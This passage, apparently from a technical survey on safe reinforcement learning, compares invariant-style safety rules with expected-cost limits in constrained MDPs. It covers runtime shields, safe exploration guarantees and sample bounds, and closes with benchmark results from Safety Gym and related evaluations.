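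Lagrangian methods have a deeper difficulty, because much of their theory assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below the limit. This condition keeps the set of optimal multipliers bounded. It always fails at d = 0, because no policy has a negative expected cost.

In the example, the largest value of the Lagrangian is 6 for every λ of 200 or more, which is the optimal value of the constrained problem. So every multiplier from 200 upwards is optimal, while at d = 0.005 only 200 was. At any multiplier above 200 the agent strictly prefers the Road, so a large enough fixed penalty enforces the invariant without a coin toss. The same is true in every finite CMDP with discounted reward and a feasible policy, because an unsafe policy can at best tie with the safe optimum at the smallest optimal multiplier, and so does worse at any larger one.

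With continuous actions there may be no such penalty. Suppose a driver chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, earns a reward of x and crashes with probability x². The only safe choice is x = 0. With a penalty of λ ≥ ½ per crash, the driver maximises x − λx² by choosing

x = 1/(2λ).

At λ = 100 this gives a speed of 0.005 and a crash probability of 0.000025. A larger penalty makes the driver slower, but no finite penalty makes the speed zero. The best reward under a limit d is √d, and the slope of this curve is infinite at d = 0, so a small enough risk always adds more reward than a finite penalty subtracts.

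Setting d = 0 also means that the multiplier can never decrease, because the usual rule adds αJ_C(π) to λ after each round and this amount is never negative. This causes no trouble in an exact calculation. If α = 1,000 and λ starts at zero, the agent takes the Ledge for ten rounds while λ rises by 20 each time. When λ reaches 200, the agent switches to the Road (if ties go to the Road), the expected cost drops to zero, and λ stays at 200. The endless cycle seen at d = 0.005 therefore does not occur.

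A real learner rarely reaches an expected cost of exactly zero. Many policy networks end in a softmax layer, which gives every action a positive probability, so no amount of training can make them satisfy the constraint in the example. If such a network still takes the Ledge once in a hundred runs, its expected cost is 0.0002, and λ rises by 0.2 every round. Errors in estimating the expected cost also accumulate. An early estimate that is too high by 1 adds 1,000 to λ, and no later update can remove it. Eventually the penalty outweighs the reward in the training signal, and the agent learns little about its task.

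Designers can restore some slack by choosing a small positive limit, but then the constraint no longer expresses the invariant. Another option is to replace the cost by a signed safety margin. Zhang and colleagues train a network that gives each state its own multiplier λ(x), and they move it towards

max{ λ(x) + ρF(x), 0 },

where ρ is a positive penalty factor and F(x) is at most zero exactly when the policy stays safe from x. If F is the discounted count of unsafe steps, it is never negative, and the multiplier still cannot fall. But F can also be a reachability value with its sign reversed. It is then negative wherever the agent keeps well clear of danger, so the multiplier can fall there. The constraint must hold at each starting state separately, because values of −10 and 1 average to −4.5 although the agent fails from the second state. A reachability value is also a worst margin and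 not a sum of costs, so this remedy gives up the CMDP.

### Within the limit at Start and over it later

When the limit d is 0.005, the best policy in the ledge example has the agent choose at random at Start whether to take the Ledge. If it takes the Ledge, the expected cost of the rest of the run is 0.02, four times the limit, and this rises to 1 if the agent then slips onto Ice. The agent has followed a feasible policy throughout, because the CMDP limits only the expected cost calculated at the start.

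With an invariant, a policy that almost surely stays safe from the start also almost surely stays safe from every state it can reach. If the agent had a 10 per cent chance of reaching some state y, and a 1 per cent chance of a violation from there, its chance of a violation from the start would be at least 0.1 per cent rather than zero.

Ordinary MDPs have a similar consistency, known as Bellman's principle. Whatever state the agent has reached, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from there. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a CMDP can violate this principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through his example. From the starting state x, the agent moves with probability ½ to a first group of states and with probability ½ to a state y. At y it chooses action a or b. Once the agent enters a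 group, it never leaves.

| Group | How the agent gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance from x | $0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Action a at y | $10 | at most 0.05 |
| 3 | Action b at y | $20 | 0.1 |

The expected share of time in bad states must be at most 0.125. If an agent starts at x and plans to choose b, its expected share is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit, so it has to plan to choose a. But an agent that starts at y under the same limit should choose b, which gives twice the reward and an expected share of 0.1.

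Chong and colleagues show that the original policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. What remains for y is the original limit minus what the other branches use, divided by the probability of reaching y:

(0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.05.

The same arithmetic works in the ledge example. Once the coin has selected the Ledge, the remaining limit is (0.005 − 0.75 × 0)/0.25 = 0.02. On Ice, which the agent reaches with probability 0.005, the remaining limit is 0.005/0.005 = 1, which allows the agent to fall with probability 1.

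A limit on the average can thus be very loose in unlikely branches. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time on average. If they don't win the lottery and live carefully, they are broke 20 per cent of the time. If they win, they can save the money or squander it. When the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best policy is to squander it, because the winning branch hardly affects the average. If the chance were one in a million, a winner could be broke all the time and the average would rise only from 20 to 20.00008 per cent.

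An agent that replans during a run must track how much of the limit remains. Suppose a run consists of ten ledge crossings and the limit for the whole run is 0.005. If the agent replans at each crossing and checks each plan against the full 0.005, it could take the Ledge with probability 0.25 every time. Its chance of a fall would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, nearly ten times the limit. An agent that replans under an invariant can use the same rule at every crossing.

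Haviv recommends a limit that must hold with probability one on every trajectory, which restores the consistency. But no policy meets such a limit in his example, because half the trajectories enter group 1, where the share is 0.2. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions affect. They would drop the limit for group 1 and keep it for groups 2 and 3. The agent would then choose b whether it starts at x or y.

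Whether this is an improvement depends on what the limit is for. With b, the overall share is 0.15, still above the original 0.125. If the bad states represent pollution from a fleet of factories, the total matters, so it makes sense for one factory to emit less because others emit more. If they represent danger to the person in this run, it's hard to see why their risk should depend on branches that can no longer happen.

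### One trajectory or all of them

One trajectory that enters Pit proves that the policy violates the invariant, but no single trajectory shows whether its expected cost is above 0.005.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of this difference. A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense is a set of allowed trajectories. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of trajectories, or equivalently a set of allowed systems. In one of the paper's examples, a service contract requires that "the mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second". This is a property, because each execution either meets it or does not. "The mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" is a hyperproperty but not a property, because fast executions can make up for slow ones. An almost-sure budget is like the first requirement, and a CMDP's limit is like the second.

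No finite set of observed executions can refute the second contract, because a system that contains all of them might still have enough fast executions to bring the mean down. A thousand falls in a thousand runs do not logically contradict a 0.005 chance of falling, although the probability of that record would be 0.005¹⁰⁰⁰. Testing can make a violation of the limit very unlikely or nearly certain, but it cannot prove one, whereas a single trajectory that ends in Pit proves that the invariant is violated.

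Someone who has the model can refute a limit on expected cost with a finite list of paths, by recording transition probabilities in the states of each trajectory, as Clarkson and Schneider describe. For the policy "always Ledge" and a limit of 0.005, one path is enough, since Start, Ice, Pit has probability 0.02 and a cost of 1. If a policy could fail in a thousand different ways, each with probability 0.00001, the list would need more than 500 paths for the same limit. Refuting an invariant never takes more than one path, and that path can have any positive probability.

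Removing trajectories can also break a limit on expected cost but not an invariant, because an invariant that holds for all trajectories holds for any subset of them. The agent that takes the Ledge in a quarter of its runs has an expected cost of 0.005 only because the other three quarters bring the average down. If roadworks close the Road and the agent has to take the Ledge every time, the expected cost rises to 0.02. Engineers often narrow a system's options after approving it, for example by adding a scheduler or fixing a setting that used to vary. If the requirement is a limit on expected cost, they then have to check it again.

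### What a runtime monitor can enforce

A shield acts while the agent is running and has access only to the current trajectory. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes what any such mechanism can enforce. Its monitors check a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider notes that replacing the bad step with an acceptable one makes no essential difference. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it must evaluate each execution on its own and reject a bad one after finitely many steps.

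A positive limit on expected cost is not a safety property, so no monitor that sees one run at a time can enforce exactly that limit. It can enforce a stricter condition, such as blocking the Ledge in every run. This keeps the expected cost below 0.005, but the agent earns 6 instead of 7. The monitor could also allow each proposal to take the Ledge with probability 1/4. This keeps the expected cost within the limit for every agent, but it also interferes with an agent that already meets the limit by taking the Ledge in a quarter of runs, reducing that to one run in sixteen.

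A monitor that remembers earlier runs can treat 1,000 successive runs as one long trajectory and block the Ledge after the fifth fall, so that the observed average over those runs never exceeds 0.005. This may be what a fleet owner wanted from the limit. Formally, though, the monitor enforces an almost-sure budget on a longer trajectory, which is a safety property.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because it cannot stop time from passing.

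In the ledge example, the monitor can block the agent's choice of the Ledge, but it can only observe, not prevent, the slip onto Ice and the fall. Basin and colleagues also require that a monitor never stops an execution that obeys the rule. By this standard "never enter Pit" is not enforceable, because blocking the Ledge also stops the 98 runs in 100 that would have reached Goal. The enforceable rule is "never take the Ledge", which the fixed-point algorithm derives from "never enter Pit".

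This qualifies the claim that an invariant can be judged on one trajectory. A lucky trajectory over the Ledge satisfies "never enter Pit", but the policy that produced it does not. The shield has to block some harmless trajectories, but it does not have to block any policy that satisfies the invariant.

Schneider also points out that monitors are easy to combine, since two monitors on the same program together enforce both rules. This works only if the program can be stopped at any time, which is not true of a moving car. At Fork, where one action leads to Flood and the other to Fire, separate shields against Flood and Fire would leave the agent with no action to take.

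### What each side can claim

Supporters of CMDPs can say that their framework contains invariants as a special case, provided that costs are non-negative, the limit is exactly zero and the state records whatever history the rule depends on. Sun and colleagues also argue that it covers more, because sometimes a certain number of violations is acceptable, as in a video game where the player can take a given number of hits before losing. But a player who loses on the sixth hit must take no more than five in every game, and an average of five does not ensure that. Their example supports an almost-sure budget better than a limit on expected cost.

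An invariant cannot express a positive limit on expected cost. Compare an agent that takes the Ledge with probability 0.25 and one that takes it with probability 0.5. Both have the same possible trajectories, so any condition on states holds for both agents or for neither, even if the states include the full history. A limit of 0.005 on expected cost allows only the first agent. In this sense, the CMDP is the more expressive framework.

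Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov condition can check an expected cost one step at a time, but a checker can't apply it during a run from the trajectory alone. The agent would also have to declare its action probabilities and a budget for every state that might come next, including those it will not reach, and the checker would have to know the transition probabilities.

Supporters of invariants can point out that a shield works without the agent's probabilities, its plans for other branches or the exact chance of a slip, and that its guarantee holds from every state the agent can reach. Setting a CMDP's limit to zero to express the same rule removes the exchange rate between risk and reward and the room for trade-offs, which were the main reasons for using a CMDP.

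## What must be known before learning starts

The fixed-point algorithm requires the set of possible transitions, and the linear program for a CMDP also requires their probabilities. A learning agent usually starts with neither. It can learn both by acting, but it may try actions that the constraint forbids.

Knowing in advance which actions are dangerous matters less if the constraint applies only to the finished policy, because the agent can then train in a simulator, where its mistakes harm no one. If the constraint also applies during training, as it does for a robot that learns on a factory floor, the agent has no harmless way to find out which actions are dangerous.

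### The first action

Suppose an agent at Start can go left or right, and one of these actions leads to Pit. In world A it is left, and in world B it is right. Before its first move, the agent has the same information in both worlds, so it goes left with the same probability x in both. It falls with probability x in world A and 1 − x in world B, so the probability of falling is at least ½ in at least one of them. If only one of 20 actions is safe, the same argument shows that the agent falls with probability at least 95 per cent in the worst case. A better learning algorithm can't lower these bounds, because the agent has not yet learned anything.

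Zhao and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation that, without prior knowledge of the dynamics, no method can guarantee a state-wise constraint will hold during training. They consider it more realistic to learn the constraint from as few samples as possible.

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, describe a learner that starts without such knowledge. It keeps a table with an entry B(s, a) for each state and action, where 0 means "no known danger" and −∞ means "can lead to damage". All entries start at 0. After a transition to s′ with damage d (0 or 1), the learner updates the entry by

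B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

The logarithm is −∞ if there was damage and 0 otherwise. In the ledge example, suppose that Ice has only one action. The first fall into Pit sets the entry for Ice to −∞, but the entry for the Ledge is still 0. The Ledge's entry changes only when the agent slips onto Ice again, and by then the second fall is certain. After that the agent never takes the Ledge, so its final policy satisfies the invariant, but the agent has fallen twice during training.

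### What designers supply instead

To keep an agent safe while it learns, the designer has to give it something it would otherwise learn by failing.

| Prior knowledge | What it would mean in the ledge example |
|---|---|
| A model of what can follow each action | The Ledge can lead to Ice, and Ice leads to Pit, so the agent never tries the Ledge |
| A safe fallback controller | The agent can always take the Road, and needs good evidence before it tries anything else |
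| Smooth costs | If the agent could choose how close to the edge to walk, the danger at one distance would indicate the danger slightly further out |
| An emergency stop | Someone can lift the agent off the Ice before it falls |

Some machines come with a fallback. A robot arm on a workbench can usually stand still, but an aircraft in flight can't.

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues rely on a model, while Goodall's relies on a fallback controller and still allowed violations early in training.

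### Guarantees that cover the whole of training

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) proves a safety guarantee for every step of every training episode. Before training, the agent knows which states can follow each action, and it has one safe policy whose costs it also knows. It does not know the transition probabilities or the other safety costs.

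Before learning starts, the agent needs a safe policy and must know which states each action can lead to. Without the safe policy, nothing could keep the first episode safe. If the agent wrongly believed that an action might lead to an unsafe state, it would never try that action and might lose reward in every episode. If it overlooked an unsafe state that an action can lead to, it would eventually end up there.

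The agent first repeats the safe policy to collect data. It then estimates the cost of each transition and adds an allowance for uncertainty. Working backwards from the last step of the episode, it permits an action only if two conditions hold for every possible next state:

- the estimated cost of the transition, including the allowance, is within the limit
- the next state itself has a permitted action.

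This is the fixed-point algorithm with estimated costs. As the agent collects data, the allowance shrinks and more actions become permitted.

The constraint holds throughout training with a probability that the designer chooses, such as 99 per cent. The total reward lost, compared with the best safe policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes reduce the average loss per episode to about a tenth. The loss also depends on the margin between the starting policy's costs and the limit. Shi and colleagues prove a minimum loss for any safe algorithm, and one term in it is proportional to 1 over the square of this margin, so halving the margin quadruples that term.

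The agent can judge actions it has not tried because costs are a linear function of known features. The proof also assumes that the agent can move gradually from the known safe action towards any other. The agent in the ledge example cannot do this, because no action lies halfway between the Road and the Ledge.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) replaces the safe policy with an emergency stop. Its method, MASE, estimates the safety cost of each action and an error bound on that estimate. The agent takes an action only if the estimate plus the bound is below the current threshold. If no action in the next state qualifies, the agent stops before the violation and returns to the start. It also receives a penalty for the action that led there, which is larger when the cost estimates are more certain.

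The error bound depends on how smoothly the cost changes. Suppose a vehicle has measured a cost of 0.2 at a speed of 10, the limit is 0.5, and the designer knows that the cost changes by at most 0.05 per unit of speed. All speeds up to 16 are then safe. If the cost turns out to be 0.3 at 16, the vehicle can go up to 20. If the cost could jump abruptly, the vehicle could not use a measurement at 10 to tell whether 11 is safe.

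MASE guarantees that all of training is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, if the error bounds are valid with that probability. Like the guarantee of Shi and colleagues, this is a chance constraint on the training process, even though the condition at each step has the form of an invariant.

The emergency stop is a strong assumption because, in the formal model, it returns the agent to the start from any state with certainty. The agent could then recover even from ice, and would have to look only one step ahead. The assumption is reasonable for a slow robot with a supervisor beside it, but not for a car that is already too close to a wall. Wachi and colleagues note that human intervention can be too expensive in hazardous places, and suggest that an agent could learn to return to the start by itself.

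### "Zero violation" in a constrained MDP

A limit on expected cost is much easier to respect during training. Suppose the agent knows that the Road is safe, but all it knows about the Ledge is that a run can cost at most 1. With a limit of 0.005, it can take the Ledge in one run out of 200 from the start, because the expected cost would be 0.005 even if the Ledge always led to Pit.

As the agent gathers data, it can try the Ledge more often. After 1,000 trips with 20 falls, it can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a fall is below about 0.029, so it may take the Ledge with probability 0.17. With more data, that probability approaches the optimal 0.25. The agent needs some slack for this, because it could not try anything more dangerous if the known policy already had an expected cost of 0.005.

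Castellano and colleagues cite work by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) on learning policies for CMDPs with "zero or bounded constraint violation". In a CMDP, zero violation means that no policy used during training has an expected cost above the limit. The agent in the example achieves this, although it has fallen 20 times. Bounded violation is weaker, because it lets policies exceed the limit as long as the sum of the excesses stays below a fixed number, however long training lasts. A learner that starts without a feasible policy can't do better than this in general, because its first policy may already be over the limit. CPO's bound for each update guarantees neither, since at ordinary settings it allows costs far above the limit.

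An agent with a limit on expected cost can learn from failures because the limit permits some of them. Under an invariant, the same agent could never try the Ledge.

### Finding the possible transitions in a simulator

If training takes place in a simulator, the agent may fail as often as necessary, so the main question is how many samples it needs before its final policy is safe. Castellano and colleagues answer this question for the minimal damage budget, a quantity that depends only on which transitions are possible. If the total damage budget is zero, the constraint is an ordinary invariant.

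The method assumes a sampler that can start from any state and action and return a random next state. The agent draws N samples for each state-action pair and lists every transition it has seen. The list can't include an impossible transition, so the only possible error is leaving out a transition that can occur.

Suppose every possible transition has probability at least μ. Then N samples miss a given transition with probability at most (1 − μ)^N, which is at most e^(−μN). With |S| states and |A| actions, there are 2|S|²|A| combinations of a state, an action, a next state and damage or no damage. The probability of missing any possible transition is therefore at most 2|S|²|A| e^(−μN). To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

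N ≥ (1/μ) log(2|S|²|A|/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm.

For six states, two actions, μ = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, this gives 50 × log 14,400, or about 479 samples per state-action pair and 5,748 in total. Reducing δ to 0.001 adds only 115 samples per pair, while reducing μ to 0.002 multiplies the number of samples by ten.

If its list of transitions is complete, the algorithm finds the minimal budget exactly, even if it estimates their probabilities poorly. Standard bounds for learning a nearly optimal policy grow with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted loss of reward, and with 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99. Castellano and colleagues' bound contains neither factor, because detecting a transition is easier than estimating its probability.

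In the ledge example, a single slip onto Ice is enough to rule out the Ledge under the invariant. A CMDP needs an estimate of the chance of Ice, and estimating that 2 per cent chance to within a tenth of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 19,000 samples. If the agent believes that the chance is 0.018, it takes the Ledge with probability 0.005/0.018, or 0.28, and its true expected cost is 11 per cent over the limit.

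### Why "never" cannot be learned in general

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict this. It considers algorithms that, in every environment, find with probability at least 1 − δ a policy whose chance of satisfying a given rule is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on the rule, ε, δ, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. For rules in linear temporal logic, the paper proves that such an algorithm exists only if some fixed number of initial steps is always enough to tell whether a trajectory satisfies the rule. "Stay out of Pit for 1,000 steps" meets this condition, but "never enter Pit" does not.

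In one example, an agent in state g has two actions. The first leads to a harmless state h with probability p, and the second leads to a forbidden state q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. An agent that always takes the first action never reaches q, while one that always takes the second reaches it almost surely, for any p > 0.

The agent doesn't know which action is which, and both look the same until it has seen a transition out of g. With N samples, it sees no such transition with probability at least (1 − p)^N. It then has to guess, and in one of the two possible environments the guess is wrong at least half the time. To succeed with probability 1 − δ in both, it needs

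½ (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.01, an algorithm needs at least 194 samples if p = 0.02, and about 3.9 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for reliable success rose steeply as p shrank.

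A time limit removes the difficulty. Suppose the rule covers only 1,000 steps and ε is 0.01. If p is below 1 in 100,000, even the wrong action breaks the rule with probability less than 0.01, so the agent may choose either. If p is larger, about 460,000 samples will include a transition out of g with 99 per cent probability. Without a time limit, any positive risk eventually matters, even one too small to have appeared in the data.

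*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a similar proof for safety properties and relates the result to robustness. Suppose a robot can either stay in room A forever or move permanently to room B. In one world, A is perfectly safe and B has a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident at each step. In the other world, the rooms are reversed. The transition probabilities of the two worlds differ by only a billionth, but the best policy for one almost surely ends in an accident in the other.

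Discounted totals are robust in this sense. At γ = 0.99, an accident that has a cost of 1 and a one-in-a-billion chance of happening at each step adds at most about one ten-millionth to the expected cost. Discounting gives later steps little weight, so late harm adds little to the total in a CMDP, and an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a finite number of samples.

### What the minimum probability contributes

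The two results are compatible, because Castellano and colleagues assume that the designer knows μ. If p in the example of Yang and colleagues is at least 0.02, the formula with three states, two actions and δ = 0.01 gives 410 samples per pair, while the lower bound is 194 samples in total. Both numbers grow without limit as the minimum probability approaches zero. Yang and colleagues also point out that declaring a minimum transition probability restores the guarantee. According to *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, knowing which transitions are possible is also enough. For an invariant in a finite model, that knowledge makes sampling unnecessary, because the fixed-point algorithm uses nothing else.

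The agent can't learn μ from its samples, because a transition that is rare enough will not appear in them. Suppose the designer declares μ = 0.02 but the chance of slipping onto Ice is really 0.0002. With 479 samples of the Ledge, the agent sees no slip with probability 0.9998^479, or about 91 per cent. In that case it concludes that the Ledge is safe and takes it in every run. So μ, like the limit on wind speed in a continuous system, is an assumption about the world that the proof relies on but can't verify.

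The source of the samples also matters. In a simulator, the agent can start on Ice 479 times without any real falls. On the real ledge, it would have to reach Ice by slipping each time, which would take about 24,000 trips and cause 479 falls. However, if the simulator's builders left out a transition, the agent cannot discover it by taking more samples from the simulator.

### What clean test runs can establish

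A designer who has no model and no value for μ can still test the finished policy. Suppose it completes n independent runs without a violation. If its true probability of a violation per run is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest p that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n independent runs without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation probability per run is about 3/n. The probability could therefore still be 1 per cent after 300 clean runs, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

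The rule applies only if the policy stays the same and the test runs resemble the runs in operation. Training episodes do not count, because the policy was still changing, and a thousand runs in dry weather provide no bound for icy days.

Zero-cost runs can support a limit on expected cost. If a run costs at most 1, then 600 zero-cost runs show with 95 per cent confidence that the expected cost is at most 0.005. An invariant requires a bound of zero, which no finite number of runs can establish.

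With a known μ, testing could in principle establish an invariant too, but testing with whole runs is inefficient. Suppose a deterministic policy can reach the unsafe set only through five unlikely transitions in a row, each with probability 0.02. The sequence has a probability of 3.2 in a billion, so ruling it out with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 900 million runs without a violation. A sampler that can start from any state finds each of the five transitions separately, within a few hundred samples per state-action pair.

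## Violations and reward in experiments

Experiments can measure how often a safe learner breaks the rule during training, how often its final policy breaks it, and how much reward the learner gives up. Papers often merge these measurements into a single claim that a method is "safer" or offers a better trade-off.

### What counts as safe in Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the benchmark Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding obstacles and hazards, which are circles on the ground that it can enter but shouldn't. Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1. In their main experiments, an episode had 1,000 steps, and the limit on its expected total cost was 25.

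If crossing a hazard takes ten steps, a robot that crosses two in every episode has an expected cost of 20. This meets the limit, although every episode contains a violation. A robot that spends 250 steps inside hazards in one episode out of ten, and none in the others, also meets the limit.

CPO, which improves a policy in small steps and predicts how each step will affect the cost, did worse in these experiments than in its first tests. Its final cost was above the limit in nearly all the environments, which Ray and colleagues attributed to its approximations. Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, the trust-region method CPO is based on, came much closer to the limit.

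These results show how well a method can hold an average at a chosen value. Testing an invariant requires a limit at or near zero.

### Six tasks without a model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, looked for methods whose trained policies have no violations. Their tasks were an ant with a speed limit, a pole on a cart, a quadcopter on a circular path, a Safety Gym robot among eight hazards, an arm that pushes a cube past an obstacle, and a car in traffic. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1 in every task. All the methods extended the same learner, TD3, without a model of the environment, and each was trained five times per task.

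The table gives the results for the ant. The last column compares each method's reward with that of plain TD3.

| Method | How it treats cost | Unsafe steps during training | Unsafe steps after training | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Ignores it | 62.6% | 95.3% | – |
| Safety Layer | Corrects each action with a linear model of the next cost | 8.0% | 12.7% | 32% |
| Recovery RL | Hands control to a second policy when the estimated risk is high | 8.3% | 15.1% | 30% |
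| Lagrangian | One multiplier for all states | 8.0% | 27.2% | 35% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) | A separate multiplier for each state | 1.9% | 1.1% | 29% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) | Penalises cost in training, then corrects each action | 0.6% | 0.6% | 30% |

All the constrained methods lost about the same amount of reward, but their violations after training differed by a factor of more than 40. The Lagrangian method had about as many violations during training as Safety Layer and twice as many afterwards, so the ranking of the two could depend on which column a paper reported if it reported only one.

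USL comes from the same paper as the evaluation. Its second stage makes up to 20 small adjustments to each action, stopping once a learned estimate of future cost is low enough. This takes time, so USL could make only 400 decisions a second on the test computer, compared with 2,000 for TD3. Its violation rate of 0.6 per cent still means about six unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

The training limit was also above zero, at 0.1 on discounted future cost, and the state-wise methods applied it at every state the agent visited. At γ = 0.99, this limit rules out a violation that is certain to happen within the next 229 steps, but it allows a 10 per cent chance of a single unsafe step now, because the expected cost is exactly 0.1. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 1, USL no longer reached zero cost on the pole-balancing task, as expected, because that limit allows even a single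 violation that is certain to happen.

### One multiplier or one for each state

The Lagrangian method and FAC use the same learner, costs and limit. The Lagrangian method applies the limit to an average over states, while FAC applies it to each state separately. Comparing them therefore comes close to isolating the effect of that difference.

| Task | Unsafe steps during training, one multiplier / one per state | Unsafe steps after training, one / per state | Reward, one / per state |
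|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.0% / 1.9% | 27.2% / 1.1% | 897 / 979 |
| Pole on a cart | 9.1% / 2.1% | 0.03% / 0.02% | 232 / 214 |
| Quadcopter | 12.2% / 11.9% | 5.8% / 6.3% | 241 / 218 |
| Safety Gym robot | 4.3% / 4.0% | 2.5% / 1.8% | 12.3 / 9.7 |
| Arm | 10.4% / 4.3% | 6.3% / 3.5% | 0.77 / 0.92 |
| Car | 2.3% / 1.3% | 1.9% / 0.7% | 0.74 / 0.69 |

FAC had fewer violations during training in all six tasks, although the difference was tiny for the quadcopter. After training, it had fewer in five tasks, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals are clearly separate only for the ant and the car. It earned less reward in four tasks. On this evidence, applying the constraint at each state reduces violations and usually lowers reward, but it does not produce an invariant.

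Some of the evaluation's figures should be treated with caution. It reports 6.28 ± 4.44 per cent for both the Lagrangian method and Safety Layer on the arm task, which may be a copying error. It also gives the unconstrained quadcopter a violation rate of 48.4 per cent in one comparison and 24.2 per cent in another.

In the arm task, enforcing the constraint didn't reduce the reward. USL scored 0.96, compared with 0.16 for TD3, which ignores the constraint. The obstacle was in the most direct path, so an arm that ignored it probably got stuck there.

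In a further experiment on the pole-balancing task, Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for CPO and for Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. All three failed to learn a good policy and still incurred costs, while USL reached zero cost. They take this as evidence against limiting the cost of a whole episode. But their own table includes a counterexample on the same task: the Lagrangian version of TD3, with a limit of 0.1, had only 0.03 per cent unsafe steps and earned slightly more reward than USL. The failures could therefore come from setting the limit to exactly zero, which leaves a Lagrangian method no slack, or from the different base learners.

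### SCPO with a limit of zero

Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO, which limits the expected highest cost in a run, with eight other methods on 14 extended Safety Gym tasks. Every constrained method had a limit of zero. After training, SCPO had the lowest cost in 12 of the tasks, and Safety Layer had the lowest in the other two, both of which used a drone. SCPO's cost was above zero in all 14.

In most of the tasks, the cost at each step is the robot's depth inside a hazard, in metres. A robot that stays 5 centimetres inside a hazard for ten steps has a total cost of 0.5, and one that stays 1 centimetre inside for ten steps has a total cost of 0.1, though both broke the rule equally often. The tasks with pillars are easier to interpret, because each step in contact with a pillar adds 1 to the cost. Training lasted 6 million steps, so multiplying the average cost per training step by 6 million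 gives the approximate total.

| Pillars | Method | Contact steps during training | Contact steps per episode after training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRPO, no constraint | 16,000 | 0.290 | 2.61 |
| 1 | TRPO with a multiplier | 12,000 | 0.122 | 2.58 |
| 1 | CPO | 17,000 | 0.234 | 2.55 |
| 1 | SCPO | 2,000 | 0.004 | 2.59 |
| 8 | TRPO, no constraint | 127,000 | 3.481 | 2.61 |
| 8 | TRPO with a multiplier | 77,000 | 0.663 | 2.62 |
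| 8 | CPO | 100,000 | 0.566 | 2.64 |
| 8 | SCPO | 14,000 | 0.259 | 2.42 |

With one pillar, SCPO's finished policy had about one contact step in 250 episodes, but the robot touched the pillar roughly 2,000 times during training. Those contacts do no harm in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a real machine. With eight pillars, the finished policy averaged 0.259 contact steps per episode. That means about one episode in four contains a collision if each collision lasts one step, or about one in forty if each lasts ten.

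These figures average only two training runs per method. With four pillars, agents trained with CPO touched them 0.55 times per episode after training, compared with 0.43 for the unconstrained learner. With so few runs, this difference could easily be chance.

The reward is also a weak measure of how much safety reduces performance here. At each step, the reward is the distance the robot has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 on arrival, when the episode ends. A robot that starts 1.6 metres away therefore receives about 2.6 in total whether it goes straight there or takes a long detour. An unchanged reward shows that the robot still arrives, but not how long it takes. SCPO's 7 per cent loss with eight pillars suggests that the robot sometimes didn't arrive.

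Detours also distort the safety figures. In a test with a humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods. Zhao and colleagues explain that it took more cautious paths, so its episodes lasted longer. Spending more steps in harmless states lowers the violation rate per step, even if the number of violations stays the same.

SCPO's theoretical error bound is very loose at ordinary settings but was much tighter in practice. On a task with eight hazards, the estimated upper bound on the highest cost was about 0.001 from the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, though the two overlapped slightly at the start of training. Zhao and colleagues still strongly recommend adding a separate safety monitor, in effect a shield, before anyone uses an SCPO policy in a safety-critical application.

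### The same method in two papers

USL had the fewest violations after training in at least four of the six tasks in the 2022 evaluation. It did badly in the SCPO experiments. With a point robot and eight hazards, its cost per episode was 0.592, higher than the unconstrained learner's 0.541.

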